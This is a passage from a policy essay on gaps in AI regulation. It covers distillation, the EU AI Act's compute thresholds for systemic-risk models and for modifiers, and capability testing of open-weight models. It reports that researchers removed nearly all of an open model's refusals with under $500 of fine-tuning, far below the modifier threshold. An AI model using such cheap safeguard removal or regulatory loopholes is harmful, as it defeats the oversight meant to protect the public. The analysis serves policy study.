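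Such a clause also requires proof that distillation took place. Chen and Du's test can find traces of a teacher in small students, but to use it, a regulator would need the teacher's reasoning and a set of comparison models. A company that had distilled a competitor's model without permission would have little reason to disclose it.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The count includes computation spent on generating synthetic training data, which could include a teacher model's answers, but generating those adds very little. If the teacher used a trillion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, generating the 29 billion tokens that Alibaba might have collected from Claude took about 6 × 10²² operations, under 1% of the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below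 the threshold because of its abilities, and this is the Act's best way to cover a distilled copy.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training computation. For Kimi K2.5, that would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Yong and colleagues removed nearly all of the model's refusals on a standard test with under $500 of training. At $2 an hour for a chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, $500 buys about 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly one five-thousandth of the threshold. The threshold sensibly exempts small companies that adapt a model for customer service, but it also exempts a cheap change that can matter a great deal for safety.

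The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing hacking risks has a different gap. The Next Web reports that it covers certain closed frontier models but, so far, no open ones.

Regulators could instead test what a model can do, however its developer made it. This would cover distilled copies, but somebody has to run the tests, and the results come only after training. They would still come in time to stop a company from releasing dangerous weights. After release, a regulator can pursue a company that hosts the model or sells a modified version, but can do little about a criminal who runs it privately. Clark notes that most AI policy assumes a few developers control access to their models. That assumption fails for an open-weight copy once its weights are released.
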